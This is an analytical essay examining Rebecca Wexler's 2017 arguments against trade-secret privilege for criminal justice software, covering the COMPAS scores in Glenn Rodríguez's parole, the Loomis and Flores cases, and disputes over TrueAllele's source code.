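# Rebecca Wexler's 2017 Articles on Secret Algorithms in Criminal Justice

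## What the two articles argued

In June 2017 the American lawyer Rebecca Wexler published two articles about software that police, courts and prisons in the United States use against people who cannot examine it. By then, such software was used at most stages of a criminal case. Police departments used forecasting programs to decide where to patrol, and crime laboratories used statistical programs to interpret faint traces of DNA. Judges and parole boards consulted risk-assessment instruments, which use a questionnaire to score how likely a person is to reoffend, break prison rules or miss court. Wexler wrote about the ownership of these tools, while most of the public debate concerned their accuracy and racial bias. Private companies had built nearly all of them, and many treated the inner workings as trade secrets, withheld even from defendants whose liberty depended on the results.

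"Code of Silence" appeared in the Washington Monthly, a political magazine, on 11 June 2017. "When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail" followed in the New York Times two days later. Wexler held a Yale fellowship at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, where she defended people in cases involving computer-derived evidence. She was also lawyer in residence at the Data & Society institute and a visiting fellow at Yale's Information Society Project.

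Wexler had been writing about the subject for almost two years. In a *Letter to the Editor* (2015), which the Marshall Project published that October, she compared prosecutors' problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company used covert software to cheat emissions tests on 11 million diesel cars. Regulators had tested the cars from the outside and missed the fraud, so she argued that outside tests of forensic software could miss faults too. She mentioned coding errors that had shifted DNA statistics by a factor of ten and led Australian prosecutors to replace 24 expert statements. She asked for a right to inspect code but did not discuss the law that stood in the way. Her draft law review article, *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2017), posted that February, attacked that law, a particular rule of evidence, and the two June articles made the same case to the general public.

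### Why a privilege raises the bar

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects from misappropriation for as long as its owner keeps it secret. Unlike a patent, which bars everyone else from using an invention for twenty years, it does not stop rivals from using what they discover independently or by taking the product apart. Software firms had new reasons to prefer secrecy. Wexler notes in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that the Supreme Court made software harder to patent in 2014 and that Congress created the first federal right to sue over stolen trade secrets in 2016.

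A trade secret privilege governs what happens when someone on trial asks to see the secret. This rule of evidence lets the owner refuse to disclose it in a court case unless the other side shows sufficient need. California's version, *Evidence Code Section 1060*, allows the refusal so long as it does not tend to "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

The less drastic alternative is a protective order, which lets the other side see confidential material but forbids them, under penalty, to use or share it outside the case. For example, under California's Evidence Code section 1061, a judge may restrict the secret to the lawyers and their staff, let the defendant see it only in the lawyer's presence or office, and keep any document that reveals it out of the public record.

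A defendant who wants evidence that someone else holds generally has to show that it is likely to be relevant. If the holder claims a privilege, the defendant often also has to show that the evidence could be necessary, which, as Wexler pointed out, is hard to do for evidence he has not seen. The leading example is the California Court of Appeal's 2015 ruling in the case of Martell Chubbs. Chubbs was charged with murder and wanted the source code (the human-readable text of a program) of the DNA software TrueAllele. The trial judge ordered disclosure and was willing to grant a protective order. The appeal court reversed the disclosure order and required a "prima facie, particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary. It found the defense declarations too vague because Chubbs's expert had insisted that he needed the code without explaining how he would use it.

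The court's point about the declarations was reasonable. But it also wanted to know what the code might reveal that would help Chubbs, and it treated his lawyer's evident grasp of the program's method as a sign that she could manage without the code. By that reasoning, a lawyer weakens her request for the code by learning enough about the program to ask good questions.

### From ownership to the protective order

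Wexler's argument starts from the premise that governments seldom write their own criminal justice software, and instead buy it from sellers who claim it as their property. This is mostly right, but she describes an exception herself. New York City's medical examiner claimed the same secrecy for a DNA program that it had written with public money. Wexler calls that absurd, since a government office has no market to protect. The example is hard to reconcile with her statement in the New York Times that private ownership is "the root of the problem", but it supports her suspicion that secrecy claims can be a way to avoid scrutiny.

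Wexler then argues that the owners refuse to disclose their algorithms on any terms. In one California case, the defense lawyer offered to sign a protective order covering TrueAllele's code, but the court still refused to order the code disclosed.

Wexler also argued from the purpose of trade secret law, which is usually justified as a way to encourage investment in new ideas by stopping competitors from free riding on the results. A defense lawyer is not a competitor, so withholding evidence from her does not serve that purpose. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, later reached a similar view from a much wider survey covering whistleblowers, workplace injury records and public contracts. They observe that trade secret statutes have historically defined their subject as competitive business information, and they warn that claims made outside that setting are turning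 the law into an "all-purpose seclusion doctrine".

This step proves a little less than Wexler needs. TrueAllele's maker feared that the code would reach a rival laboratory through the defense. The defense's lack of a commercial motive makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so her argument also depends on the protective order to prevent it.

Wexler points out that civil courts routinely rely on protective orders when they order companies to disclose trade secrets. Her example in the Washington Monthly is a federal judge in Delaware who ordered Coca-Cola to hand over its secret formula. After the company launched diet Coke in 1982, its bottlers argued that their existing contracts for Coca-Cola syrup covered the new drink, and they wanted the formulas to show that the two were versions of one product. Under the test in Schwartz (1985), *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v.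 Coca-Cola Co*, the company had to show that it possessed a trade secret and that disclosure might do harm. The bottlers then had to show that the formulas were relevant and necessary to prepare their case. Finally, the judge weighed that need against the harm that would remain under a protective order, which he presumed to be smaller if the recipient was not a competitor. In the earlier cases he surveyed, courts had almost always ordered disclosure once a party showed relevance and need.

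So civil litigants have to show need as well. The California court borrowed the test that defeated Chubbs from a civil case, and a rule of protective orders "and nothing more" would, on paper, require less of a criminal defendant than civil courts require of a bottler. Wexler has a reply in the finished law review article, in a passage that Boing Boing (2018) quotes. Civil parties start with broad rights to demand documents from each other, while criminal defendants start with narrow ones, so the same privilege harms the defendant more. That seems right, but neither of the June articles makes the point, and a reader of those alone would think that civil courts didn't require litigants to show need.

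Nobody ever got the formula in the Coca-Cola example, either. Wexler says that the company "chose to concede" certain disputed facts instead, which she takes as a measure of how nervous owners are about protective orders. But the company had told the court that it would not disclose the formulas even under a stringent order. In the second *Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Shreveport, Inc. v. Coca-Cola Co* ruling, Schwartz (1986) then imposed a list of facts on it as a sanction, including that 99% of the ingredients in diet Coke and old Coke were the same. He barred the company from rebutting them and made it pay the bottlers' costs. This fuller account supports Wexler's point better, because the owner kept its secret but was penalized for keeping it within the lawsuit. Chubbs's trial judge did something similar when he excluded the TrueAllele results after the prosecution refused to produce the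 code.

*Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty* (Michaels 2023) offers better evidence of ordinary civil practice than the Coca-Cola example. It compares criminal cases with patent suits, where the party requesting source code may well be the owner's competitor. Judges in patent suits generally order disclosure when the code is relevant and necessary, often on a stand-alone computer that the owner monitors. Criminal courts frequently refuse disclosure altogether, even to defendants who could hardly compete with the owner. Michaels relies on selected rulings, not a count, but the contrast supports Wexler's argument.

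Wexler hoped that the Supreme Court would agree to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a challenge to a secret risk score used in sentencing. If it declined, she argued, legislatures should limit the safeguards for trade secrets in criminal proceedings to "a protective order and nothing more". The Court declined, as the law blog Written Description recorded in October 2017. Her proposal would remove only the extra hurdle for trade secrets, and defendants would still not get whatever they asked for. Pamela Samuelson, reviewing the law review article for Jotwell, notes that criminal discovery is already limited and that judges can refuse abusive requests.

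### The objections she concedes

Wexler admits in the Washington Monthly that protective orders can fail because people cheat. She answers that a company can already sue anyone who steals its secret, and that the accused should not have to make up for any shortfall in that protection. This is a persuasive argument about who should bear the risk, because a company that sells evidence to prosecutors chose to be involved, unlike the defendant. But it does not show that the risk is small. Wexler offers no figures on how often secrets leak despite protective orders, and a lawsuit can compensate a company for a lost secret but cannot make it secret again.

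A related concern is that in a small field the defense's expert may work for a rival of the code's owner. Wexler gives the same answer to this, though California's statute offered a better one. Section 1061 lets a judge require an expert's name and employment history, and tells the judge to withhold approval from an expert who competes with the owner, "unless no other experts are available". That exception could matter in a field this small. One of the consultants who advised Chubbs's lawyer to ask for the code had helped to develop a program similar to TrueAllele. I would guess that vetting makes the problem manageable in most cases, but not all.

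Companies most often object that disclosure would kill innovation. Wexler responds by citing competitors that disclosed more. Defendants could access the code of STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, under protective orders. HunchLab, which sold crime forecasts to police, used only open-source code, revealed all its input variables and shared its models and training data with outside researchers. Jeremy Heffner, a product manager there, told her that the predictive model took up a tiny part of the company's time and that the value lay in gathering data and building a usable interface. CivicScape, a start-up in the same field, had published its source code in March 2017.

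These examples show that some firms in 2017 thought disclosure was compatible with their business, but little more. CivicScape had been open for three months when the article came out, and a firm that makes its money from data and service loses less by publishing its code than a firm whose value is in the code. Wexler does not rely only on these examples, however. She says a protective order is the right protection even where disclosure could ruin a company, and that claim depends on her answer about leaks.

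Wexler also grants that some secrecy serves enforcement rather than profit, because the guilty would evade tax audits or airport screening if they could predict them. But she argues that police can abuse this justification by buying a technique from a company and then calling it a trade secret.

### Three police tools

Her main example is the Stingray, a device that imitates a mobile phone tower and collects information from nearby phones. Its manufacturer, the Harris Corporation, asked federal regulators to keep the details confidential to protect law enforcement and its own competitive position, and police departments signed agreements to conceal even the device's existence. Daniel Rigmaiden, arrested in 2008 for wire fraud and identity theft, represented himself from prison and found the handwritten word "Stingray" in a 14,000-page court file. According to Boing Boing (2016), he got other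 people to search for the name online, which led to records of a purchase by Maricopa County, Arizona.

Wexler credits him with making later rulings against warrantless Stingray searches possible, but leaves out that he lost his own motion to suppress the evidence. The ACLU, which had filed a brief in the case, complained that the FBI had never explained the device's full reach to the court that approved its use. Others did benefit. SADO's *Stingray Update* (2016) reports that federal judge William Pauley threw out evidence drug investigators had found by using such a device without a warrant.

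Her remedy would have done little for Rigmaiden at the start, because a protective order helps only a defendant who knows what to ask for, and he did not yet know that the device existed. Abolishing the trade secret privilege would also have left Harris with its other reason for silence, the needs of law enforcement. Wexler's reply on police secrecy therefore only partly succeeds. It removes a commercial excuse but leaves courts to judge the investigative reasons on their merits, and she does not supply standards for doing so.

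PredPol, another seller of crime forecasts, had spent six years on its system and earned an estimated $5–6 million a year from it. In January 2016, under public pressure, the company published a general description of its algorithm. Researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group rebuilt the algorithm from that description and ran it on police records. Even with crime spread evenly across a city, the algorithm picked out the areas that were overrepresented in the records. More patrols there would produce more crime reports, which would seem to confirm the forecast.

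Wexler says the problem comes from the data, not the algorithm, but the two are hard to separate because the feedback loop needs both skewed records and a program that treats reported crime as actual crime. She is right on the larger point that outsiders could demonstrate the effect because they knew how the program worked, but they learned this from a public document. Under a protective order, a defense expert who found the same loop could use the finding in one case but could not disclose it elsewhere. That remedy helps the individual defendant, whereas the PredPol example supports publication, which Wexler favours in places but does not ask courts to order.

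### A story and a brief

Nearly all of these concessions and complications are in the Washington Monthly article, a long piece of reporting built around a letter from Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose risk score had counted against him at a parole hearing. Wexler interviewed him and people at two of the software companies, and she gave some space to the other side's concerns. The New York Times op-ed is closer to a lawyer's brief. It is much shorter but covers more technology: gunshot sensors, fingerprint and ballistics matching, software for investigating cybercrime, and face recognition systems whose developers would not release even the user manuals. In it, Wexler reports the claim by TrueAllele's developer that disclosure would let competitors steal the code, and answers that defense attorneys are "officers of the court, not would-be thieves". The op-ed leaves out her point in the magazine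 that a protective order can fail.

The two articles also differ on the facts of Rodríguez's case. According to the op-ed, he could not explain how the error in his assessment had affected his score, or persuade anyone to correct it. According to the magazine article, he had worked out the effect by comparing results with other prisoners, and had a letter from a prison official agreeing that the answer should be changed.

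## Glenn Rodríguez's parole and the COMPAS score

Rodríguez was sixteen when he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died. He was convicted of second-degree murder, and by 2016 he had spent about 25 years in prison. He had asked to move to Eastern Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in upstate New York, to take college classes. He had also trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. He had a job and a place to live arranged for his release.

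The parole board turned Rodríguez down in July 2016, writing that his release was "not compatible with the welfare of society". Wexler reports in the Washington Monthly that the panel was particularly concerned by his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a family of risk scores that Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts, prisons and parole boards. New York's version had two inputs about behavior in prison, the official disciplinary record and question 19, which asked the staff member completing the form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The coordinator who assessed Rodríguez had ticked "yes".

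Rodríguez had been in prison long enough to know many men with similar backgrounds, and some showed him their COMPAS results. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. Staff then reassessed another prisoner and changed only his answer to that question, from "yes" to "no". His score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez also found men with violent incidents in the previous two years who had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

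Rodríguez complained in writing to a supervisor. In September 2016 a coordinator replied that the answer "should be changed" and that the prison had to make sure the original form "isn't used" at his next hearing. No new form followed, so he wrote to lawyers, including Wexler, and filed a formal grievance, but in January 2017 he went back before the board with the same score. He told the commissioners that the score did not represent who he was. They questioned him at length about the crime, until one of them remarked that he had been sixteen and was still young enough to rebuild his life. The board granted parole, and he left Eastern in mid-May with 110 college credits.

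### How answers become a score

A COMPAS risk scale starts as a weighted sum. Each answer becomes a number, the program multiplies it by an input weight (how much that answer counts), and the results add up to a raw score:

raw score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is an answer and each w is its weight. The raw score means little on its own, so the program compares it with the scores of a norm group, a large set of offenders from several jurisdictions. The final score runs from 1, for the lowest tenth of that group, to 10, for the highest tenth. Northpointe normally labels scores of 8 and above "high".

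If the misconduct scale works this way, and question 19 counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then changing the answer from "yes" to "no" lowers the raw score by exactly the weight of question 19. That change moved the reassessed prisoner from the eighth tenth of the norm group to the lowest. The weight must therefore be at least as large as the gap between the bottom of the eighth tenth and the top of the first. That gap contains 60% of the norm group, so one staff member's impression had raised his score past all of theirs.

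The comparison does not show the weight itself, because a modest weight can move someone past many other prisoners if most have similar raw scores. It also does not show exactly what Rodríguez's corrected score would have been, since that depended on his other answers. The evidence is second-hand, as Wexler got it from Rodríguez. Some time had also passed between the other man's two assessments, so his age or the time since his last infraction could have affected the result. But the man with matching answers and the violent prisoners with low scores both support the same conclusion, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits their scores and Rodríguez's.

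This was enough for Rodríguez. He needed to show that the wrong answer affected his score, which is much easier than working out the formula. The prison could have shown this even more easily by re-entering his form with "no" for question 19 and checking the new score. Staff had just done this for someone else, and it required no trade secrets from Northpointe.

### Why the error survived

In her New York Times op-ed, Wexler attributes the error's survival to secrecy. The magazine's conflicting account is more reliable, because it explains how Rodríguez found the error's effect and quotes the coordinator's letter. The op-ed is right only that nobody corrected the error. An official had accepted by September 2016 that the answer was wrong, and after that the error remained because the prison did not do what it had promised.

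Secrecy had made the error harder to detect. Because Rodríguez couldn't see the weights, he had to find men with comparable records who would show him their forms, and a newer or less trusted prisoner might never have managed it. Wexler acknowledges that he "got farther than most people in his position". So the case is decent evidence that secrecy makes errors hard to detect, but not that it prevented this one from being corrected.

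Question 19 would have been a bad question even if Northpointe had published its weight. It asks for an impression, sets no time limit and does not define "notable", although the form already includes the official record. Two coordinators could read the same file and answer differently, and the source code would not show who was right. Wexler makes much the same criticism, warning that the system can compound and obscure subjectivity. Disclosure might still have helped if state officials had seen how much the question counted and dropped it.

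The board's use of the score was also odd because the score concerned misconduct in prison, while the board had to judge how Rodríguez would behave after leaving. In her opening, Wexler says only that COMPAS ranked him "high risk", which most readers would take to mean a high risk of committing another crime. A prison-misconduct score may have some bearing on that, but ten years without an infraction was more direct evidence about his conduct.

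It is uncertain how much the score harmed him. He won parole in January with the score unchanged, so the score alone did not rule out parole. He was released about four months later. If the July panel had granted parole and his release had taken as long, he would have gone home in November 2016, about six months earlier than he did.

Other prisoners were denied parole despite good scores, according to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) brought by Carlos Flores, Lawrence Bartley and other people imprisoned for crimes they committed as minors. The board rejected Flores ten times, although all his COMPAS scores in prison were low. In September 2017, a panel praised Bartley's "overall low COMPAS score" but denied him parole. A third plaintiff, Demetrius Bennett, had mostly low scores but, like Rodríguez, a "high" for prison misconduct. He said he could not find out how the program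 had calculated it.

The same complaint gives a reason to think a wrong score could still do damage. Tina Stanford, who chaired the board, testified that only the lead commissioner at each hearing has the full file. The one or two others vote from a "book copy" that contains a condensed report, the COMPAS report, a criminal record and the disciplinary record, but no letters of support or evidence of achievements. They would therefore see a mistaken score without seeing much of the case for release. But they would also see the disciplinary record, so if Rodríguez's panel worked this way, all its members could have noticed that his high misconduct score did not match that record.

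Later writers have sometimes misdescribed the error. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) cites Wexler's articles as evidence of mistakes in the criminal history data that go into COMPAS. The error on Rodríguez's form was a mistaken opinion about his behavior in prison. His criminal history was not in dispute, and checking court records would not have revealed the error.

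### Northpointe's side

Neither of Wexler's articles quotes anyone from Northpointe, but in 2020 the company did respond to Rudin, Wang and Coker, who had tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from public data. They concluded that the score did not depend on age in the simple way that Northpointe's own descriptions suggested. They also argued that outsiders who criticized COMPAS without its formula were bound to make mistakes, and that those mistakes would go unchecked. Northpointe replied that the agencies using COMPAS have full access to its variables and logic.

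Wexler reports that the parole board had no idea how the score was calculated, though she does not quote a board member saying so. The two statements could both be true. An agency may be entitled to see how a program works even if its parole commissioners never ask, and the Flores plaintiffs allege that the commissioners either never asked or accepted a refusal. Someone can also know which variables a program uses without knowing how it weights them. An agency's access does not help a prisoner if the agency does not know how the score is calculated or will not share that information.

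### *Loomis* and the right to check the answers

Wexler had wanted the Supreme Court to take the case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. The judge who sentenced him to six years referred to his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that the program's secrecy prevented him from testing the scores' accuracy and that it improperly took his sex into account.

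The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in July 2016, the same month that the parole board turned Rodríguez down. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questions and answers on his report even if he could not see the weights. It also held that counting sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. But it barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required the reports they receive to carry written warnings, including that the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores.

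The Wisconsin court heard Loomis's challenge and rejected it, so Wexler overstated the problem when she wrote that it "can't be heard" while the details remained secret. But she was right that nobody outside the company could tell how much his sex had counted. Rodríguez's experience also exposes a weakness in the court's reasoning. The court thought that being able to check the answers would protect Loomis, but when Rodríguez checked his and found a wrong one, he only got a letter.

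The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, thirteen days after the op-ed appeared, and gave no reasons. This left the Wisconsin ruling in force without endorsing it, and courts elsewhere remained free to decide the constitutional question differently.

### *Flores v. Stanford*

New York's parole system produced a better test of Wexler's remedy. In March 2018, people serving potential life sentences for crimes they committed before age 18 sued the parole commissioners in federal court. They argued that the board gave them no meaningful chance of release based on maturity and rehabilitation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the judge dismissed some of their claims in 2019 but let the plaintiffs proceed under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process.

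COMPAS mattered to the suit because the plaintiffs believed it counted youth against them. Documents Northpointe had already produced confirmed that age affected the risk scores but did not show by how much. On 12 February 2021 the court therefore ordered the company, which was not a party to the suit, to hand over the norm group data and two regression models, the statistical formulas behind its scores for general and violent reoffending. The order did not cover the prison-misconduct scale that had counted against Rodríguez.

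A protective order allowed only eight named lawyers to read the material. They could not discuss it with their clients, and no expert could see it without Northpointe's consent or a court ruling. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not understand the models on their own and wanted to show them to Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist who had led the 2020 paper. Northpointe refused, calling the material its "most proprietary information" and saying that giving Rudin access would threaten its "very existence".

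Northpointe had some reason to be wary of Rudin, who had said publicly that the company should be put out of business and that she was trying to uncover what was inside COMPAS. In an *Opinion & Order* of 28 September 2021, Judge Judith McCarthy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York called these comments "troubling" but rejected the objection. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had no plans to. She had sworn to obey the protective order, and breaking it would ruin her professionally. McCarthy also noted that a leak would cost the company money, which a court can usually remedy with damages or an injunction, but would not endanger public safety.

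This is close to what Wexler had proposed in 2017. The company predicted that disclosure would ruin it, and the judge responded by tightening the conditions of access. Rudin would receive the material only on paper, could not copy or "manipulate" it, had to destroy her notes when the case ended, and could not use what she learned in her other work. The judge also recognized that a protective order allowing only lawyers to see the material can be useless when the secret is a statistical model.

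The conditions also had drawbacks. More than seven months passed between the order to produce the models and the ruling that let the plaintiffs' expert read them. A ban on manipulating the data could also make it hard to test how the models treat young people, since such tests normally require running the numbers on a computer. The public learned nothing about the weights. When the plaintiffs filed their new complaint in June 2022, they still called COMPAS a "black box" and alleged only "on information and belief" that it sometimes treated youth as an aggravating factor. Rudin may have found little, or the order may have stopped the plaintiffs from saying more.

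*Flores* is also an easier case for disclosure than the ones Wexler worried about most. The plaintiffs were in a federal civil suit, so they had to show that the material was relevant, and the company then had to justify any restriction, whereas Martell Chubbs, in the California DNA case, had to show need first. Northpointe also argued that the models hardly mattered, since every named plaintiff but one had favorable scores. L'Mani Delima, who was convicted at thirteen, had a high score for violence. McCarthy answered that the claim concerned how the formula treated young people in general, so it did not depend on each plaintiff's own score. Delima was no longer a named plaintiff by June 2022.

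Wexler's proposed law would not have applied to Rodríguez's parole hearing, because it covered criminal courts and parole hearings are held outside them. According to the *Flores* complaint, the board does not allow lawyers to appear at parole interviews, so nobody present could have received a secret that only lawyers may see. A prisoner in his position would have to bring a separate lawsuit, as the *Flores* plaintiffs did, and it took them three and a half years to get the models to an expert.

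### Parole in New York since then

The *Flores* suit has not produced a ruling on whether the board's use of COMPAS is constitutional. In February 2023 the judge told the parties to discuss a settlement and declined for the time being to certify a class. The parties were in mediation that May. In June 2026 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing, with no relief granted.

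In July 2025, the parole board voted unanimously to propose a rule giving "great weight" to the characteristics of young offenders (Gavin, 2025, *State Parole Board Would Consider Brain Development in Release of Minors*). WSHU (2025), a public radio station, described the proposal as a response to the class action. The proposal would keep COMPAS in parole decisions. A comment by the Correctional Association of New York (2025), which monitors the state's prisons, lists the sections that would change, and the list does not include the provision requiring the board to consider risk scores. That requirement grew out of a 2011 law, and courts have enforced it. A state appeals court ordered a new hearing because the board had not used the required assessment, according to a summary in the New York Appellate Digest, *Parole Board Should Have Used Risk Assessment Instrument*.

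As McCarthy described the rule in 2021, the board must also explain a parole denial that departs from a score. This helps someone like Flores, who had low scores and was repeatedly denied parole. It would do little for someone like Rodríguez, because the rule doesn't require an explanation when the board follows a high score, even a mistaken one.

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025) deals much more directly with what went wrong in Rodríguez's case. It would let prisoners review their risk assessments two months before a hearing and ask for corrections. The prison department would have to check the records immediately and fix any error it confirmed before the form reached the board. A prisoner could appeal a refusal. If the board had denied him parole using an assessment with an error that worsened his overall score, he would get a new interview within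 two months of the error's discovery. The bill doesn't require Northpointe to disclose anything. Rodríguez's coordinator had already confirmed the error, so the bill would have legally required what she promised.

It might not work as well for a prisoner whose coordinator stood by the answer to question 19, because an opinion is harder to prove wrong than a date or a conviction. The bill would also make the assessment presumptive evidence of a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the board could override it only by giving detailed reasons. That would help people with low scores, but it would make any mistake the review did not correct more damaging. Versions of the bill go back to the 2015–2016 session, before Wexler's articles, and the current one is still in committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1861* (2025) page.

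## DNA software and the fight over source code

Both of Wexler's articles discuss TrueAllele, a program whose DNA results can help to put someone in prison, not just keep him there as a COMPAS score can. Mark Perlin developed the program and sells it through his Pittsburgh company, Cybergenetics. By 2021 it had featured in more than 850 criminal cases, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), and even the government laboratories that ran it did not have its source code.

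### What the program calculates

Forensic DNA tests measure the lengths of DNA fragments at a fixed set of locations. A person inherits one variant, or allele, from each parent at each location, so a sample from one person shows at most two lengths there. An analyst can compare these lengths directly with a suspect's.

A mixture from three or four people is much harder to read. Their alleles overlap, and the copying process that makes DNA measurable also creates small false signals. In a tiny sample, a real allele may fail to appear, or contamination may add a stray one. Analysts often cannot tell how many people contributed, let alone which alleles belong to whom.

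Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly such a sample points to a particular person. It tries out a huge number of possible combinations of DNA profiles and gives more weight to those that better explain the measurements. TrueAllele does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of random sampling that concentrates on the more plausible combinations. The result is a likelihood ratio:

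likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

Suppose the first probability is 2 in 100 and the second is 2 in a million. The ratio is then 10,000. The data are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not, but this does not mean that he is 10,000 times more likely than not to have contributed. Keith Inman, a forensic scientist who testified for the defense in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025), explained that in a population of eight million, a ratio of 10,000 would falsely include about 800 people.

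Judges make this mistake too. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the most important ruling in favor of disclosure, New Jersey's Appellate Division describes the ratio as comparing the probability that the suspect contributed DNA with the probability that someone else did.

### Why an expert might want the code

Scientists validate these programs by running them on samples whose contributors they know. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to President Obama, known as PCAST, said evaluators should ask whether the method is valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. Validation studies help answer both questions, but a program that is right about every sample in a study can still be wrong about a kind of sample the study left out.

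Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, made this point in a brief in *Pickett*. They added that people from Cybergenetics or law enforcement had written or taken part in 35 of the 36 studies before the court. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, noted that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's evidence was newer than any of the studies.

Perlin told the court that the program had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take a person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. But a reviewer would not need to read all of it. Heimdahl and Matthews said that records of bugs and changes would help a reviewer find the parts to examine, and the defense had asked for development records as well as the code.

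Reading source code cannot settle every dispute about a result, however. *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (Thompson, 2023) describes a case in which TrueAllele and its rival STRmix analyzed the same item. Both programs favored the conclusion that the defendant had not contributed DNA, STRmix by a factor of 24 and TrueAllele by a factor of at least 1.2 million. Both might have been working exactly as their developers intended, because these factors also depend on each program's statistical assumptions.

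### Chubbs, Johnson and Robinson

In The New York Times, Wexler wrote that the 2015 ruling against Martell Chubbs was probably the first by a U.S. appeals court to uphold a trade secret privilege in a criminal case. She said courts elsewhere were citing it to deny defendants access to secret evidence.

Billy Ray Johnson met the same obstacle at his trial in Kern County, California. The jury convicted him on 24 counts, including rape, robbery and burglary, over four break-ins in the summer of 2013. According to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Billy Ray Johnson, Jr* (2019), his lawyer pointed out that two laboratories had obtained different results with TrueAllele, and offered to sign a protective order in return for the code. The judge refused because the defense had not shown precisely how the code would help, and no defense expert had submitted a declaration saying so. The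 judge also stopped the defense's DNA expert from testifying about how different settings could change the results, because she had never used the program.

Michael Robinson faced the death penalty in Pennsylvania for two murders, and TrueAllele had matched his DNA to a bandanna found near the scene. The Washington Monthly article reports that the judge denied Robinson access to the code in 2016, partly because Perlin might decline to testify if access were granted, "seriously handicapping the Commonwealth's case". By that reasoning, an expert gains more control over how the defense can examine his work as the prosecution's need for him grows.

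The jury acquitted Robinson of all charges in February 2017. The acquittal does not show that TrueAllele was wrong, because jurors could have accepted that the DNA was his and still doubted that he was the killer. His case shows an unfair procedure, but neither his case nor Johnson's is evidence that secret code has convicted an innocent person.

### Perlin's reply

Perlin (2017) answered Wexler's op-ed three days later in *Computers are helping justice*. He says he submitted the article to the Times and received no response.

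Perlin began with evidence that Wexler had left out, a zip tie that the attacker in Johnson's case had dropped in the road and that a DNA database had linked to Johnson. The county laboratory and Cybergenetics had then analyzed the mixed samples separately, and Perlin wrote that their results agreed. He cited 34 validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals, and said that a dozen attempts to keep TrueAllele out of court had failed. His company had published the mathematics and let the defense test the program on its own data for free. He also described how TrueAllele had helped free Darryl Pinkins, an Indiana man wrongly convicted of rape, by finding five DNA profiles in evidence where older methods had found two.

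The DNA on the zip tie seriously weakens Wexler's example. An analyst read it by hand, and the defense's own expert agreed that Johnson was the main contributor. The California appeal court upheld Johnson's convictions in July 2019 without deciding whether he should have had the code. It held that any error was harmless because the evidence against him was overwhelming even without the disputed DNA results. That evidence included shoe prints, phone records and videos of someone prowling outside women's homes at night. However, the zip tie result, the strongest DNA evidence in the case, did not depend on TrueAllele, so it is not evidence that the program handled the harder samples correctly.

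The two laboratories agreed less than Perlin suggested. Both strongly linked Johnson to a stain on one victim's shirt, though Perlin's ratio of 740 million was more than seven times the county laboratory's highest figure. For a purse strap, Perlin reported a ratio of 43 in favor of a match, while the county laboratory called the result inconclusive. Its analyst called any ratio below 10,000 inconclusive unless it amounted to an exclusion, so this conflict does not necessarily indicate a fault in the code. Even so, the appeal court accepted that Johnson had made "a strong showing that the software produced arguably inconsistent results", and said the software was the most likely place to find an explanation.

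Perlin makes a serious case for testing a program over reading its code, because running it on known samples measures how often it errs. But his own view of testing is disputed. PCAST reported that he had called it "mathematically impossible" for his approach to implicate the wrong person. Perlin denies saying this and says he argued for more testing. According to Thompson, John Buckleton, the developer of STRmix, was at the meeting and said in 2023 that he remembered it as PCAST did. Buckleton is a competitor of Perlin's, but Thompson also recalls hearing Perlin make similar remarks at scientific meetings.

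Perlin never explains why a protective order would not be enough, even though Johnson's lawyer had offered to sign one. He compares trade secrets to what clients tell their lawyers and to reporters' confidential sources. But a source may be harmed as soon as anyone learns his name, while showing code to a defense expert harms a company only if the code spreads beyond that expert.

### New York City's program

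New York City provides the best evidence against relying on tests alone. Its medical examiner's office wrote a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool and had used it in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to give the source code to one defendant. Wexler reported that experts soon found an undisclosed function in the code that was likely to help prosecutors.

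Nathan Adams, a systems engineer who often testifies about DNA software, examined the code. According to Upturn's brief in *Pickett*, he found coding errors and saw that the program did not use the methods described in its validation studies. Heimdahl and Matthews told the same court that the hidden function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The office later announced that it would phase out the program.

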